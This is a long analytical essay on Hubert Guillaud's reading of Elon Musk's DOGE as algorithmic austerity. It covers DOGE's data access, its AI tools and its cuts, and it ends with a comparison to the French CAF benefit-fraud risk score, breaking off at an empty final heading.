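# Hubert Guillaud on Elon Musk's DOGE and the automation of US federal administration

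## Who Hubert Guillaud is and what DOGE was

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about automated systems and their effects on work, politics and public services, mainly in the online publication *Dans les algorithmes* ("Inside the algorithms"). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a White House body that President Donald Trump created by executive order on 20 January 2025 to cut federal spending. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led it in practice until the end of May 2025. In those four months, DOGE staff gained access to the databases of federal agencies, and the administration dismissed employees, ended contracts and dismantled at least one agency.

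Guillaud had by then spent years criticising automated calculation in public life. In light of that criticism, DOGE can be read as a case of algorithmic austerity, meaning the use of automated calculation to ration public services or to cut public staff and spending. Whether this reading holds depends on both what DOGE did and what Guillaud has claimed. His own claims are hard to establish because much of what appears under his name summarises somebody else's work.

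### Guillaud's career and general argument

Guillaud was for a long time editor-in-chief of InternetActu.net, a French news site on digital technology, and an expert at the Fing, a French think tank in the same field, according to the introduction to Souveraine Tech's interview *Tous les rouages du numérique* (April 2022). Framasoft, an association that promotes free software, republished some of Guillaud's articles from *Dans les algorithmes* on its blog every Sunday in July and August 2026, so the same text can appear under two dates.

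In 2025 La Fabrique published Guillaud's book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society"). The opposition in the title goes back years in Guillaud's interviews. When Souveraine Tech asked what the world was chasing with all its new tools, Guillaud answered that it was always money, arguing that digital technology spreads only because it allows new economies of scale and that the point of connecting everything (accounts to orders, financial information to logistics) is to gain competitiveness. A year earlier, in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, Berthier (2021) had introduced another interview with Guillaud by describing a "symbiosis" between the neoliberal project and the digital one. Berthier's examples included school guidance, social benefits, Covid measures and platform work. If that diagnosis is right, better-designed software would not help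 much, since its purpose would stay the same.

This argument depends on the word "only". Public bodies have also adopted software to make fewer mistakes or to reach more people, and readers who accept that will want each case argued separately. A financial motive is easier to establish for DOGE than in most cases because its leader announced a savings target in dollars. Both interviews took place years before DOGE, however, so neither is about it.

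### Telling Guillaud's claims from those of others

*Programmer la prise de pouvoir* ("Programming the seizure of power"; Guillaud, 2026), dated 2 October 2026 and filed under the "Doge" tag on *Dans les algorithmes*, presents *Technologie du coup d'État*, a book by another journalist, Thibault Prévost. Only Guillaud's name appears at the top of the page, but after a paragraph of presentation the text is the book's introduction, in Prévost's words. A reader could easily credit Guillaud with Prévost's claims.

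In a short, strongly worded presentation, Guillaud writes that Prévost dissects the digital putsch that has taken place since the start of Trump's second term, like a recipe now available to anyone who wants to transform another political regime for good. Guillaud also writes of the "technofascism at work" and urges readers to devour the book. Guillaud uses the word "putsch" without attributing it to Prévost, so the claim is Guillaud's too. The paragraph mentions neither DOGE nor Musk, and only the tag makes the connection.

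Prévost's own text is an argument about method. It opens with a quotation from the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, who saw a modern coup as a technical problem that takes technicians to start and technicians to stop. On 6 January 2021, about 30,000 Trump supporters gathered near the White House, and some of them went on to storm the Capitol. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had announced a coup without bloodshed, but blood was shed and the coup failed. Prévost concludes that online agitation and a crowd could not overcome the institutions of the American state. On 20 January 2025, by contrast, the streets were calm, and the aim was now to change the system from inside. The heads of the large technology companies offered their infrastructure to the new government. Musk had put close to 300 million dollars into the campaign and, in Prévost's account, had thereby bought a post as the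 president's right-hand man.

The claim that Musk bought a post is Prévost's, and Prévost's evidence is the first place to check it. Guillaud recommends the book without reservation, which is a kind of endorsement, but that doesn't mean he asserts every sentence in it. Both writers favour the word "putsch", but an elected president does not carry out a putsch merely by reorganising a White House office by executive order. Justifying the word requires evidence of what DOGE's staff then did inside the agencies, which an introductory paragraph has no room for.

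More often Guillaud mixes the voices within a single article. Framablog's *Pour une IA coopérative* (2026), which republishes an article Guillaud first posted on 7 April 2026, contains long extracts from an opinion piece by Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. Krikorian's words are in italics and quotation marks, so the statement that open-source models commonly reach at least 90 percent of the performance of proprietary ones is clearly Krikorian's. Other sentences are harder to attribute. Guillaud credits the researcher Ophélie Coelho with the view that a country should work out which layers of digital technology it needs to bring back under control. The next sentence begins "to put it another way" and restates the point without naming anyone. It probably expresses Coelho's idea, which Guillaud has adopted. Guillaud's wording can also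 signal agreement, as when an association is said to have "pertinently" recalled something, where a plain "explains" would not.

French journalists use the conditional to report what they have not established themselves, and translations tend to lose this signal. Guillaud (2026), in *Employés… à se remplacer*, retells American reporting on workers who wear cameras so that companies can train robots on the recordings. Citing Business Insider, he writes in the conditional that a platform pays more than 35,000 people in some fifteen countries to do this. An English version that reads "35,000 people are paid" presents the reported figure as Guillaud's own assertion.

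Guillaud's editorials are different. In *IA : un conflit de classe* ("AI: a class conflict"), Guillaud (2026) writes in the first person and begins by admitting to a reading of the world that is "sometimes a bit binary". The claim that supporters of AI belong almost exclusively to the highest occupational classes is Guillaud's own. In the opening, it rests on what Guillaud has seen in various settings, which is weaker evidence than a survey. This matters for DOGE because the figures in Guillaud's articles on the United States often come from American reporters and are only as reliable as their reporting, while the interpretation of those figures is more likely to be Guillaud's.

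### DOGE from its creation to its end

DOGE began outside the government. Trump, then president-elect, announced it in November 2024 with Musk and the biotechnology entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy as joint heads. Ramaswamy left around the time of the inauguration. Colvin (2025), in the Fortune magazine article *How much can DOGE do?*, reported Musk's initial claim that DOGE could cut "at least $2 trillion" from the $6.75 trillion federal budget, or close to 30 percent of annual federal spending.

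Trump created DOGE by reorganising an existing unit, the US Digital Service, according to the French left-wing review Contretemps. The Obama administration had set up that unit to connect the information systems of different parts of the government. Despite its name, DOGE was never legally a department, because Congress had not established it, and its head did not need Senate confirmation. The Digital Service was a useful choice because it already had a place in the White House and a reason to work on other agencies' computers.

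It was unclear, perhaps deliberately, who ran DOGE. According to Contretemps, Trump put Musk in charge, which is accurate politically. But according to a wiki article, *Network of the Department of Government Efficiency*, Amy Gleason held the title of acting administrator while Steve Davis reportedly managed daily operations. Musk was a "special government employee", a temporary status, and had limited formal authority. Trump nevertheless described him as being in charge, and a court declared him the leader of DOGE. This gap between title and power matters to anyone who wants to hold a person responsible for a particular cut.

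Musk said in March 2025 that DOGE had about 100 employees and planned to double that number. According to *Network of the Department of Government Efficiency*, many of them were software engineers between 19 and 24 with no previous experience of government. A hundred people cannot audit the American state by reading its files one at a time, which partly explains why access to databases was so important to them. Axios' *New Trump order pours gasoline on DOGE's data quest* (2025) described a further order, in March, that required agencies to remove internal barriers to sharing data. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, described the policy as one of the budgetary "axe". Its main example is the dismantling of USAID, the agency that distributed American humanitarian aid abroad.

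Musk's target shrank quickly. In January 2025, before the inauguration, he was already calling 2 trillion dollars a best case and 1 trillion a realistic hope. In March, the French economic institute OFCE (2025) calculated that even the smaller figure would mean cutting public spending by 3.4 points of gross domestic product, a fall unprecedented since the aftermath of the Second World War after adjusting for the business cycle. To OFCE, the measures announced by then seemed far from sufficient. Trump and Musk would have to give up the target or go much further, either by cutting social transfers or by making deep cuts in discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes each year, which could hardly spare defence and homeland security. Musk in effect gave up the target. At a cabinet meeting in April, the figure was 150 billion dollars for the 2026 fiscal year, less than a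 tenth of the original.

Musk left at the end of May. Some weeks later, *DOGE : un bilan loin des objectifs initiaux*, from the Belgian news site 21News, compared the results with the 2 trillion goal and found them far short. The French-language journal Le Grand Continent went further, writing that DOGE proved ineffective at reducing federal spending and, by several estimates, may have helped to increase it. Total spending is a crude measure, though, because most of the federal budget goes to pensions, health insurance and interest on the debt. Total spending can therefore keep rising even when the government dismisses many civil servants and closes an aid agency. The measure does count against DOGE's own promise, which Musk had stated as a share of total spending, but it shows much less about the damage or benefit inside particular agencies.

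Trump's order had given DOGE's temporary organisation until 4 July 2026, but by November 2025, about eight months early, DOGE had ceased to exist as a central body. That month the news agency Reuters quoted Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government, as saying that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity". *Trump's top HR official says DOGE 'may not have centralized leadership'* reported that Kupor then complained that Reuters had misrepresented his remarks, and insisted that DOGE's principles "remain alive" and still guided decisions. Reuters and Kupor agreed that DOGE no longer had a central office, but disagreed over whether that meant it had ended.

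Some of DOGE's staff stayed on in the agencies where it had placed them after its central office closed, and the closure did not in itself undo any software and data connections they had put in place. Musk returned to government work in the autumn of 2026, when the US defence secretary chose him to lead Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies of future wars, together with the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former Speaker of the House Newt Gingrich, according to Journal du Net's *Le secrétaire à la Défense US confie à Elon Musk une étude* (2026).

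## How DOGE used data and AI, and how Guillaud describes it

Guillaud compares the digital putsch to a recipe that others can now follow, but his paragraph does not list the steps. Reporting and commentary from 2025 suggest that DOGE, in rough order, got into the agencies' computers, tried to combine the data it found there, used software to pick some of what to cut, and then made the cuts. Software was central to some of these steps but hardly mattered in others.

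### Access to the agencies' computers

Contretemps describes DOGE's access to the agencies' unclassified data as unlimited. That data includes most of what the government knows about ordinary people, because classification protects national security secrets. Tax returns and disability files are normally unclassified, though they are confidential for other reasons. "Unlimited" overstates DOGE's legal access, however, since a president can instruct agency heads by executive order but cannot set aside a statute that way.

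Permissions also affect what people can do inside a system. Someone with read-only access can look at records and perhaps copy them, while an administrator can usually change them, create accounts and alter how the software behaves.

The difference between reading data and being able to change it matters most at the Treasury, whose payment system sends out most of the federal government's money. Les Économistes atterrés (2025), a group of French economists critical of free-market policy, published a note on DOGE's access to that system. Its title warns of budgetary chaos and a constitutional crisis. Normally an agency decides that it owes somebody money and the Treasury pays. The constitutional concern is that a person able to change or block payments at the Treasury could stop spending that Congress had voted, even if the agency wanted to pay. Access that only allows reading the payment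 records doesn't give anyone that power, but it still raises a privacy concern because it exposes the people and firms in them. The note draws mainly on the blog of one American writer, Nathan Tankus, so it adds little independent confirmation of what he reported.

### Joining the data silos

A data silo is a database kept separate from others by law, by technical design or by the agency that holds it. When Guillaud spoke to Souveraine Tech about connecting everything for the sake of competitiveness, he was discussing business. If the same argument were applied to the state, connecting government files would itself count as a way to save money, before anyone had decided what to cut.

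American law deliberately keeps many of these files separate, partly for practical reasons. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without their written consent, with listed exceptions. The tax code protects tax returns more strictly. People have to give the tax office information, and they report it more honestly if it stays there. If deportation officers can get tax returns, immigrants without legal status who pay income tax have a reason to stop filing, and the Treasury loses that money if they do. Separate files also limit the damage that one careless or dishonest user can do.

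One exception in the Privacy Act lets an agency's own employees see the records they need for their work. Whether it covers an engineer whom DOGE has placed in an agency depends on whether the engineer counts as that agency's employee, and on whether the work requires names and account numbers or only totals. Finding duplicate payments may well require individual records, but estimating what a programme costs does not.

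Various groups soon sued DOGE, Musk and the Trump administration, according to *Response to the Department of Government Efficiency*, and "data extraction" was among the grievances at protests around the country. Some employees of the US Digital Service resigned in protest. They had chosen to work on the government's computer systems, so they are unlikely to have resigned out of a general dislike of technology. Lawsuits are a slow remedy. A judge can order an agency to close an account, but establishing that nobody has kept a copy of the data is much harder.

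The administration argues for joining the files on the grounds that separate databases hide fraud and waste, and they can. If one agency pays a pension and another records deaths, only a comparison of their files shows that the pension is going to a dead person. Comparing files also produces false matches, for instance when two people share a name or a clerk mistypes a date of birth. Each match therefore has to be checked, and it counts as a saving only if the payment turns out to be improper.

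The second argument for DOGE, modernisation, is also reasonable in principle, since agencies that cannot exchange data ask people for the same information repeatedly. But the fact that an agency could use better software does not show that DOGE needed such wide access to provide it. *Response to the Department of Government Efficiency* reports that supporters hoped DOGE would reduce wasteful spending, and that elected representatives set up task forces to help. It also reports majority support for an agency devoted to efficiency, alongside opposition to DOGE and Musk in most polls. The polls suggest that many Americans accepted DOGE's aim but disliked its methods, though none of this evidence measures how much fraud was found.

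### What software selected

Commentators disagreed early on about the role of AI. Nover, in *Elon Musk’s government takeover is powered by AI*, presented it as a working part of the operation. Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, called AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses", arguing that officials who want to gut an agency can claim a machine will do the work, whether or not it can. If Nover is right, some cuts should be ones that would not have happened, or not so quickly, without the software, whereas Salvaggio's view implies that officials decided to cut first and turned to the software afterwards.

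The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers and pays them benefits, provides an example of Nover's kind of case. In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that a tool there used a large language model, an AI system that produces text from a written instruction, to select which contracts to mark for cancellation.

The task is also hard for a language model. A contract describes the service and the terms, but it seldom explains why the hospital needs the service, whether its own staff could provide it, or what would happen to patients if it stopped. A model that sees only the contract has to guess, and it can phrase a guess as confidently as a fact. Much therefore depends on whether the person who reads the list afterwards knows the hospital and has time to ask questions.

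The conditions for such checking do not look good. WIRED interviewed Sahil Lavingia, chief executive of Gumroad, a platform where artists and writers sell their work. DOGE had placed him at Veterans Affairs and fired him after 55 days. He described its operations as "disorganized", with little sharing of information. His account is firsthand, but it comes from one fired member who worked in one department. It fits poorly with Guillaud's image of a recipe, which implies that DOGE knew its next steps. Disorganization does not make the cuts less serious, because a group that shares little information may repeat its mistakes in several places.

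The Guardian (2025) reported in July that DOGE was also using an AI tool to create a "delete list" of federal regulations. Musk had left nearly two months earlier, so the method did not depend on his presence. Repealing a regulation takes longer than cancelling a contract because an agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite public comments and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court. The tool could speed up the search for rules to repeal, but listing a rule did not provide the legal justification for repealing it.

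According to Ivanova (2025), in *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, DOGE was also using AI to scan employees' communications. If managers dismissed people because of what the scan found, then software helped select them based on their opinions, which have nothing to do with efficiency. Even if nobody lost a job over it, the scan was surveillance, and it could have made employees more careful about what they wrote, including about waste or mistakes that a cost-cutting body should want to know about.

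### What people ordered

Many of DOGE's best-known cuts did not require software to choose the targets. Nover lists among the early targets USAID, the Department of Education and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders on behalf of their customers. Singling out a whole agency is a political choice, though software may help carry it out by closing accounts or stopping payments.

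The two kinds of cut are hard to separate at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. In March 2025 it was rolling out its own chatbot, GSAi. Fortune (2025) reported that it used several commercial language models depending on the task, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of Meta's LLaMa. In February, the GSA had suddenly dismissed more than 1,000 employees. Current and former employees told the broadcaster NPR that the agency aimed to cut staff in its public buildings division by 63 percent.

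Fortune suggested that the chatbot could be a way to justify the firings, which is close to Salvaggio's argument. The order of events supports this, because the GSA dismissed staff before trying the chatbot or measuring how much work it saved, so "automation" isn't a fair word for the result. A chatbot may help the remaining employees draft a letter or summarise a document, but that doesn't mean it can do the work of the people who left, some of whom looked after buildings.

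DOGE also closed 18F, the GSA's technology consulting unit, which had between 90 and 100 technology researchers, website designers and product managers. This is hard to reconcile with the modernisation case, because it removed people who already knew how to build software for the government, though there may have been an argument for replacing 18F with something better.

DOGE's power to make cuts on this scale came more from politics and employment rules than from code, and its opponents in Congress understood this. Government funding was due to run out on 15 March 2025. Senate Democrats disliked the Republican funding bill but supported it, a decision that the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called a slap in the face. Les Économistes atterrés attribute the decision to fear that a shutdown would give Musk and DOGE more latitude to impose severe cuts. In a shutdown, the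 executive branch decides, within legal limits, which employees keep working and which it sends home. DOGE's allies would therefore have had a list of supposedly inessential staff without needing software to produce it.

After DOGE's central office closed, Fortune's *DOGE isn’t dead* (December 2025) described DOGE as having been absorbed into the bureaucracy. Agencies may now cancel contracts or search joined databases under their own names, which makes it harder to tell a DOGE cut from an ordinary one.

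## Why Guillaud reads DOGE as algorithmic austerity

"Algorithmic austerity" (*austérité algorithmique* in French) is a label for an argument Guillaud made well before DOGE, but it would be unwise to quote it as Guillaud's own phrase. The nearest wording comes from the 2021 interview with Berthier, where Guillaud said that automation was spreading under "une politique économique d'austérité, de rigueur" (an economic policy of austerity and belt-tightening), which was hostile to both public administration and citizens. A year later, Guillaud instead described a "radicalisation" of capitalism in an interview with Souveraine Tech. Applying the argument to Musk's cuts is an inference, and it could be wrong even if Guillaud was right about the earlier cases.

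### The argument, and how far DOGE fits it

Economists usually define austerity as cutting spending or raising taxes to reduce a government's deficit. Guillaud complained to Berthier that when governments judge public services, "efficiency" too often just means lower cost. In his view, a welfare office should count as efficient when it is generous and reaches many people, regardless of how much it recovers in overpayments.

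Guillaud's next premise is that software nearly always costs less than the staff and offices it replaces. He gives the examples of a banking app, which is cheaper than thousands of advisers and their branches, and six automatic tills, which are cheaper than one cashier. A government that considers only cost will therefore keep replacing counters and clerks, even where people preferred the clerk.

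In an ordinary budget cut, a parliament lowers a total and officials work out who gets less. Calculation adds the ability to cut file by file. Guillaud told Berthier that turning a record card into a database entry changes the nature of the information, because an office can then sort files in bulk, match them and calculate with them, while forgetting that they concern people. The office can also redo the calculation as often as it likes. Guillaud objected to France recalculating housing benefit every three months, because people who rely on 150 or 200 euros a month need to be able to plan ahead. In the Souveraine Tech interview, Guillaud observed that automation makes it profitable to earn a cent per customer if there are enough customers. By the same logic, it becomes worthwhile for a state to pursue an overpayment of a few euros that no clerk would have had time to chase.

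Guillaud's main example of errors is the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of benefit fraud. When services share data, one office's mistake can lead to wrong decisions in another, and the poorest families suffer most because they depend on the most services. Guillaud added that governments choose whom to check, building systems to track benefit fraud by poor people but none to track tax evasion, which costs far more.

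Guillaud concluded that automation, as governments practise it, erodes people's rights, and that its main purpose is to reduce the number of beneficiaries. The purpose is much harder to establish than the erosion of rights. The Dutch scandal shows serious harm, but an agency can cause harm with a system it bought to shorten queues. Guillaud gave Berthier no internal document or ministerial instruction that would show what the officials intended.

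DOGE easily fits the premise about cost, since Musk announced a sum before anyone had examined the services. The evidence about replacing staff is thinner. *AI and Civil Service Purges*, published on the American security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, repeats one government official's view of DOGE's plans. The official, who was tracking DOGE, told The Washington Post that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines."

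The premise about calculation fits DOGE least well. The contract reviews at Veterans Affairs did go file by file, but the closure of USAID was a blunt cut that didn't require an algorithm. By early March 2025, according to Ifri, the administration had ended 83 percent of the agency's programmes and put the rest under the State Department, and at least 2,000 people had lost their jobs.

The people who bore the mistakes also differed from those in Guillaud's examples. The parents whom the Dutch government had wrongly accused could at least vote against it. Patients at foreign clinics that ran on American aid had no vote and no realistic way to appeal, while dismissed civil servants had unions and lawyers. If the argument is that errors fall on those least able to contest them, the aid cuts support it better than the dismissals do, although software seems to have had little to do with choosing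 which aid to cut.

DOGE can be seen as an extreme case of something familiar or as something new, depending on which feature one looks at. Bertolucci uses it as the example in an article on "algocracy", a form of rule in which privately directed algorithmic systems gradually absorb public institutions. Bertolucci says this is happening faster and more widely than the changes under New Public Management, which brought business methods into government from the 1980s. Speed and breadth are differences of degree, so they are compatible with Guillaud's argument.

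But Bertolucci also describes public bodies controlled by a "nobility of the algorithm", which is a claim about who decides. In ordinary austerity, a parliament votes on the budget, whereas DOGE helped stop spending that Congress had already approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel such money has to ask Congress. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about 9 billion dollars, most of it foreign aid, months after the programmes had stopped. Stopping programmes before asking Congress is different in kind from ordinary austerity, and the pursuit of lower costs doesn't explain it.

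### What happened to spending and jobs

Blot (2025), in *Faut-il couper dans les dépenses fédérales américaines ?*, treated Musk's target of 2 trillion dollars as a permanent reduction in total federal spending. Spending instead rose by roughly 4 percent, from about 6.75 trillion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 to about 7 trillion in the following one, according to the Treasury's accounts.

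This comparison is crude because the second year includes almost four months under President Biden, and a before-and-after figure cannot show what the government would have spent without DOGE. Le Grand Continent relayed the claim that DOGE may have increased spending. That claim depends on an estimate of spending without DOGE, so it is less certain than the claim that spending rose.

Payroll's small share of the budget explains much of the result. Pay and benefits for civilian employees make up roughly 5 percent of federal spending, so removing a tenth of those employees saves about half of one percent, even if nobody has to replace them. The budget usually grows by more than that in a year. Musk could not have reached his target through staff cuts even if he had dismissed every civilian employee.

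DOGE claimed much more, reporting savings of about 214 billion dollars on its website by October 2025. The total included cancelled contracts, grants and leases, asset sales, staff cuts and other items, but DOGE published details for only part of it. Many of the contract entries used the ceiling, the most an agency may spend under a contract. If the ceiling is 10 million dollars but the agency would have ordered services worth 3 million, cancelling the contract saves 3 million, while a list based on ceilings shows 10 million. Some entries were also plainly wrong. In February 2025 reporters found that DOGE had entered a contract worth 8 million dollars as 8 billion. The total also mixes one-off gains with sums spread over several years, so it can't be compared directly with one year's spending.

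The job losses are easier to confirm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found about 270,000 fewer federal employees in November 2025 than in January, a fall of roughly a tenth. More than half of the drop came in October, after paid leave ended for many employees who had accepted an offer to resign and stay on leave until the end of September. The Bureau counts people on paid leave as employed. The figure covers retirements, resignations and unfilled posts as well as dismissals, so it reflects the administration's whole staffing policy and does not show how many of the losses were due to DOGE or to any software.

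That paid leave also accounts for most of the best-known estimate of what DOGE cost. In July 2025 the Democratic minority on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that DOGE had wasted 21.7 billion dollars. Of this, 14.8 billion was for about 200,000 people who had accepted the resignation offer and were paid for up to eight months without working. Another 6.1 billion was for more than 100,000 employees whom agencies had dismissed or kept on long leave. The remaining 4 percent or so came from smaller losses, such as interest that the Energy Department did not earn on loans it had frozen.

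The minority had a political interest in a high number, though its method is public and the main items are simple multiplication. The bigger problem is that it counted the cost of the departures but not the later savings. Once a post has been empty for as long as its former holder was on paid leave, the government has recovered the money, and it saves from then on. Whether the public also gains depends on what the person used to do. The $21.7 billion is best read as the cost of cutting staff quickly, most of which a slower reduction through retirements would have avoided.

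### Whether "austerity" is still the word

US government spending did not fall in 2025, so the label "austerity" is wrong if it means that a government spends less. Guillaud can reasonably reply that he does not define austerity by total spending. In the 2021 interview, he described it as a policy hostile to public administration and to the people who depend on it, which a government can pursue while its overall spending rises. Discussing the mainly American movement to defund the police, he noted that police budgets for technology and equipment had soared, while savings tended to come from staffing.

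The staff cuts at the tax service are the best American evidence for this reply. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside it. Tax inspectors bring in more money than they cost, so a government mainly trying to reduce the deficit would be unlikely to start with them. The cuts also match Guillaud's old complaint that states pursue the poor and leave tax evaders alone. That summer, Congress passed a law that reduced spending on Medicaid, the health insurance for people with low incomes, but cut taxes by much more. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to add 3.4 trillion dollars to deficits over ten years. DOGE did not write it, but the law suggests that reducing the deficit was not the programme's unifying aim.

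Guillaud also does not assume that automation saves money. *L'IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?* (Guillaud, 2026) discusses an article in The Economist about the British government, which hopes to save billions with AI. Guillaud doubts that the savings will come, because citizens now use AI too and ask more of public offices. Even if a chatbot can draft an objection to a parking fine in a minute, the council still has to answer it. On this view, a government that automates and cuts staff to save money may lose the staff without getting the savings.

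This reply makes the charge of austerity hard to test, however, because it allows for rising spending, rising deficits and failed savings. The charge needs to be tied to specific claims that could have proved false: that staff numbers fell, that services were cut or got worse, and that calculation helped bring this about. Staff numbers certainly fell. Services clearly suffered in foreign aid, but elsewhere this has to be shown agency by agency. The claim about calculation is the weak one, and the word "algorithmic" depends on it.

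### Other readings of DOGE

Salvaggio avoids that weakness, because AI can serve as an excuse even if it doesn't work. Salvaggio argued that it only has to shift the discussion from whether a workforce or a regulator should disappear to how AI would replace it. The dismissals at the General Services Administration fit this account better than Guillaud's picture of calculation as a working tool. Salvaggio's account also doesn't need to explain why the savings failed to appear in spending, because it doesn't assume that anyone expected them. But when Salvaggio called DOGE a political coup on 9 February 2025, less than three weeks after it began, the word was largely a forecast.

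Evidence that control over public money had moved could support this reading. The shutdown discussed in Les Économistes atterrés' *Le DOGE, Musk et le Trésor US* (2025) might have provided some, since the administration would have had to choose which bills to pay first, but the Senate averted it with a vote in March. The cancelled aid programmes are stronger evidence, because the executive stopped money that Congress had approved.

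*DOGE Blitzkrieg* (Roberge, Chartier-Edwards and Galaretta, 2026) offers a related reading centred on Musk. It treats DOGE as "artificial intelligence statecraft", meaning governing through AI and the display of it, and presents Musk as the embodiment of a tech oligarchy that combines wealth, political power and new technology. Unlike austerity, this reading explains why Musk, who already had a rocket company and a social network to run, would want access to the government's files. It is harder to reconcile with what happened after he left, when the search for regulations to delete continued and some of his staff stayed on. Either the oligarchy was never mainly about one man, or the officials who stayed had their own reasons for continuing, perhaps including the American right's old ambition to cut the civil service.

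Guillaud disagrees most sharply with people who think DOGE did a sensible thing badly. Schneier's blog called using AI to make government more efficient "a worthy pursuit" and noted that it was not new, but objected that DOGE was disregarding mandates from Congress. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (September 2025) is harsher about Musk. It describes his vision as having more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public, but holds that a different administration could put the same technology to good use.

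Guillaud told Souveraine Tech that technology is never neutral and always serves some ideology. This is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because he also asked Berthier why governments do not build systems that help people claim the benefits they are entitled to, and called for a digital technology that would serve "aid" instead of constraint. He must therefore think such software is possible. The disagreement is over whether a change of government would be enough to produce it. Guillaud thought not, and told Berthier that no programme of the right, the centre or the social democrats would do so. DOGE alone can't settle the question, since one administration's conduct is poor evidence about what another would do.

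### From austerity to power in Guillaud's later writing

By October 2026 Guillaud was writing about the United States mostly in terms of power. In the presentation of Prévost's book, he writes of a digital putsch and of technofascism, and does not mention budgets or savings. Prévost's introduction defines "technofascism" as an incongruous marriage between the libertarians of Trump's movement and the mystics of Silicon Valley. Guillaud uses the word without defining it, so he may not mean exactly the same thing by it.

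Eleven days later, Guillaud (2026) published *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps*, a long reading of a book on "end times fascism" by the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein and the activist Astra Taylor. Guillaud writes that each of Klein's books helps explain the confusion of current events, and credits Klein and Taylor with deciphering a convergence of apocalyptic fanaticisms. Such fanaticism is far removed from cost-cutting, since people who expect the world to end have little reason to balance a budget.

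The dates suggest that DOGE's failure to save money did not push Guillaud from one theory to the other. On 8 November 2024, before Trump announced DOGE, *Dans les algorithmes* reviewed Prévost's previous book, with the question of whether there would be an alternative to technofascism as the review's title. Guillaud had already expressed his concern with power in 2021, when he told Berthier that societies should keep powers separate and that digital technology tends to blur them together by making it easy to cross-reference databases and open them to distant users. That concern is closer to what alarmed people about DOGE than anything in the same interview about the cost of cashiers.

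Guillaud's "Vous préférez le muskisme ou le fordisme ?" ("Do you prefer Muskism or Fordism?"), published on 6 July 2026, falls between the two themes. Its title echoes a comparison by the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. Their *Muskism as Fordism* begins from the likeness between Musk and Henry Ford, two manufacturers who were hailed as geniuses and used their own media to spread reactionary views. "Fordism" usually refers to an economic order built on mass production and mass consumption, so the comparison raises the question of what kind of economy Musk stands for. The title alone doesn't show how Guillaud answered that question or whether his answer involved DOGE.

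Guillaud also continued to write about the older theme. His article on British savings appeared on 19 November 2026, after both pieces on fascism, and its last heading is a question about the risk of an automated state that leaves people no means of appeal. He filed it under "public policy" and used the "Doge" tag for the article about the putsch.

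## The comparison with French public administration

When Guillaud presents Prévost's book, he does not name France among the regimes that might follow the American recipe. His complaints about French offices are older and concern everyday matters such as housing benefit. He returns to them briefly in his November 2026 article on the British government, where he asks what will happen when the CAF's AI agent runs out of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The CAF (Caisse d'allocations familiales) is the local office that pays family, housing and minimum-income benefits. A point-by-point comparison between such offices and DOGE extends Guillaud's argument with details that are not his.

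If algorithmic austerity describes more than one American episode, it should also appear in French agencies, even though no billionaire runs them. The CAF is the best agency to examine because its critics have read part of its code.

### The CAF risk score

Every month the local CAF offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, according to *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) by the Cnaf, the national fund above them. The Cnaf's software gives households a risk score that helps decide whom staff check first. The score estimates the risk of an overpayment, which can result from fraud or from a mistake such as misreading a form.

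The data come from the files the CAF already holds on each household. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, writes in *CAF* that the older model used variables selected from about a thousand. The software recalculated the scores on the first of each month, for households totalling more than 32 million people.

A document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains the arithmetic of that model. Each variable has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The software adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest risk. The usual conversion in models of this kind is the logistic function:

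score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

With this function, a yes-or-no factor with the highest coefficient multiplies the odds of an overpayment by about 2.4, whatever else is in the file. Three factors with coefficients of 0.5 each together multiply them by about 4.5. Several ordinary characteristics can therefore move a household to the top of the list, even if none is decisive alone.

CAF staff then check some of the high-scoring households, but these checks are a small part of the total. The Cnaf counted 31.5 million checks on 6.4 million claimants in 2024, and 92 percent were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with another body, such as the employment service. The other 8 percent amount to about 2.5 million checks. The CAF also selects some households at random and others because their declarations conflict with another agency's records.

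La Quadrature du Net found that being poor, being unemployed, receiving minimum benefits or living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raised the score. Green deputies listed further factors in an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, including being a single mother, receiving the disability allowance and changing rent several times in a year. The deputies wanted to ban targeting by family situation, income or type of benefit.

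Many benefit errors come from the rules themselves. Benefits that depend on income, rent and household composition go wrong more often when these change, and poor people's circumstances change a lot. The model can therefore be defended as accurate, but the state is still writing complicated rules for the poorest claimants and then treating the resulting mistakes as a reason to check them more closely than others. Improving the model would only make this targeting more precise.

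The Cnaf also points out that checks help claimants. A quarter of the 1.68 billion euros corrected by checks in 2024 was money the CAF owed to households. But that total covers every kind of check, and the score ranks households by the risk that they were overpaid, even if an inspector may well discover an underpayment. Guillaud's complaint that governments do not build systems to help people claim benefits therefore applies quite directly to the score.

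### The new model and the court case

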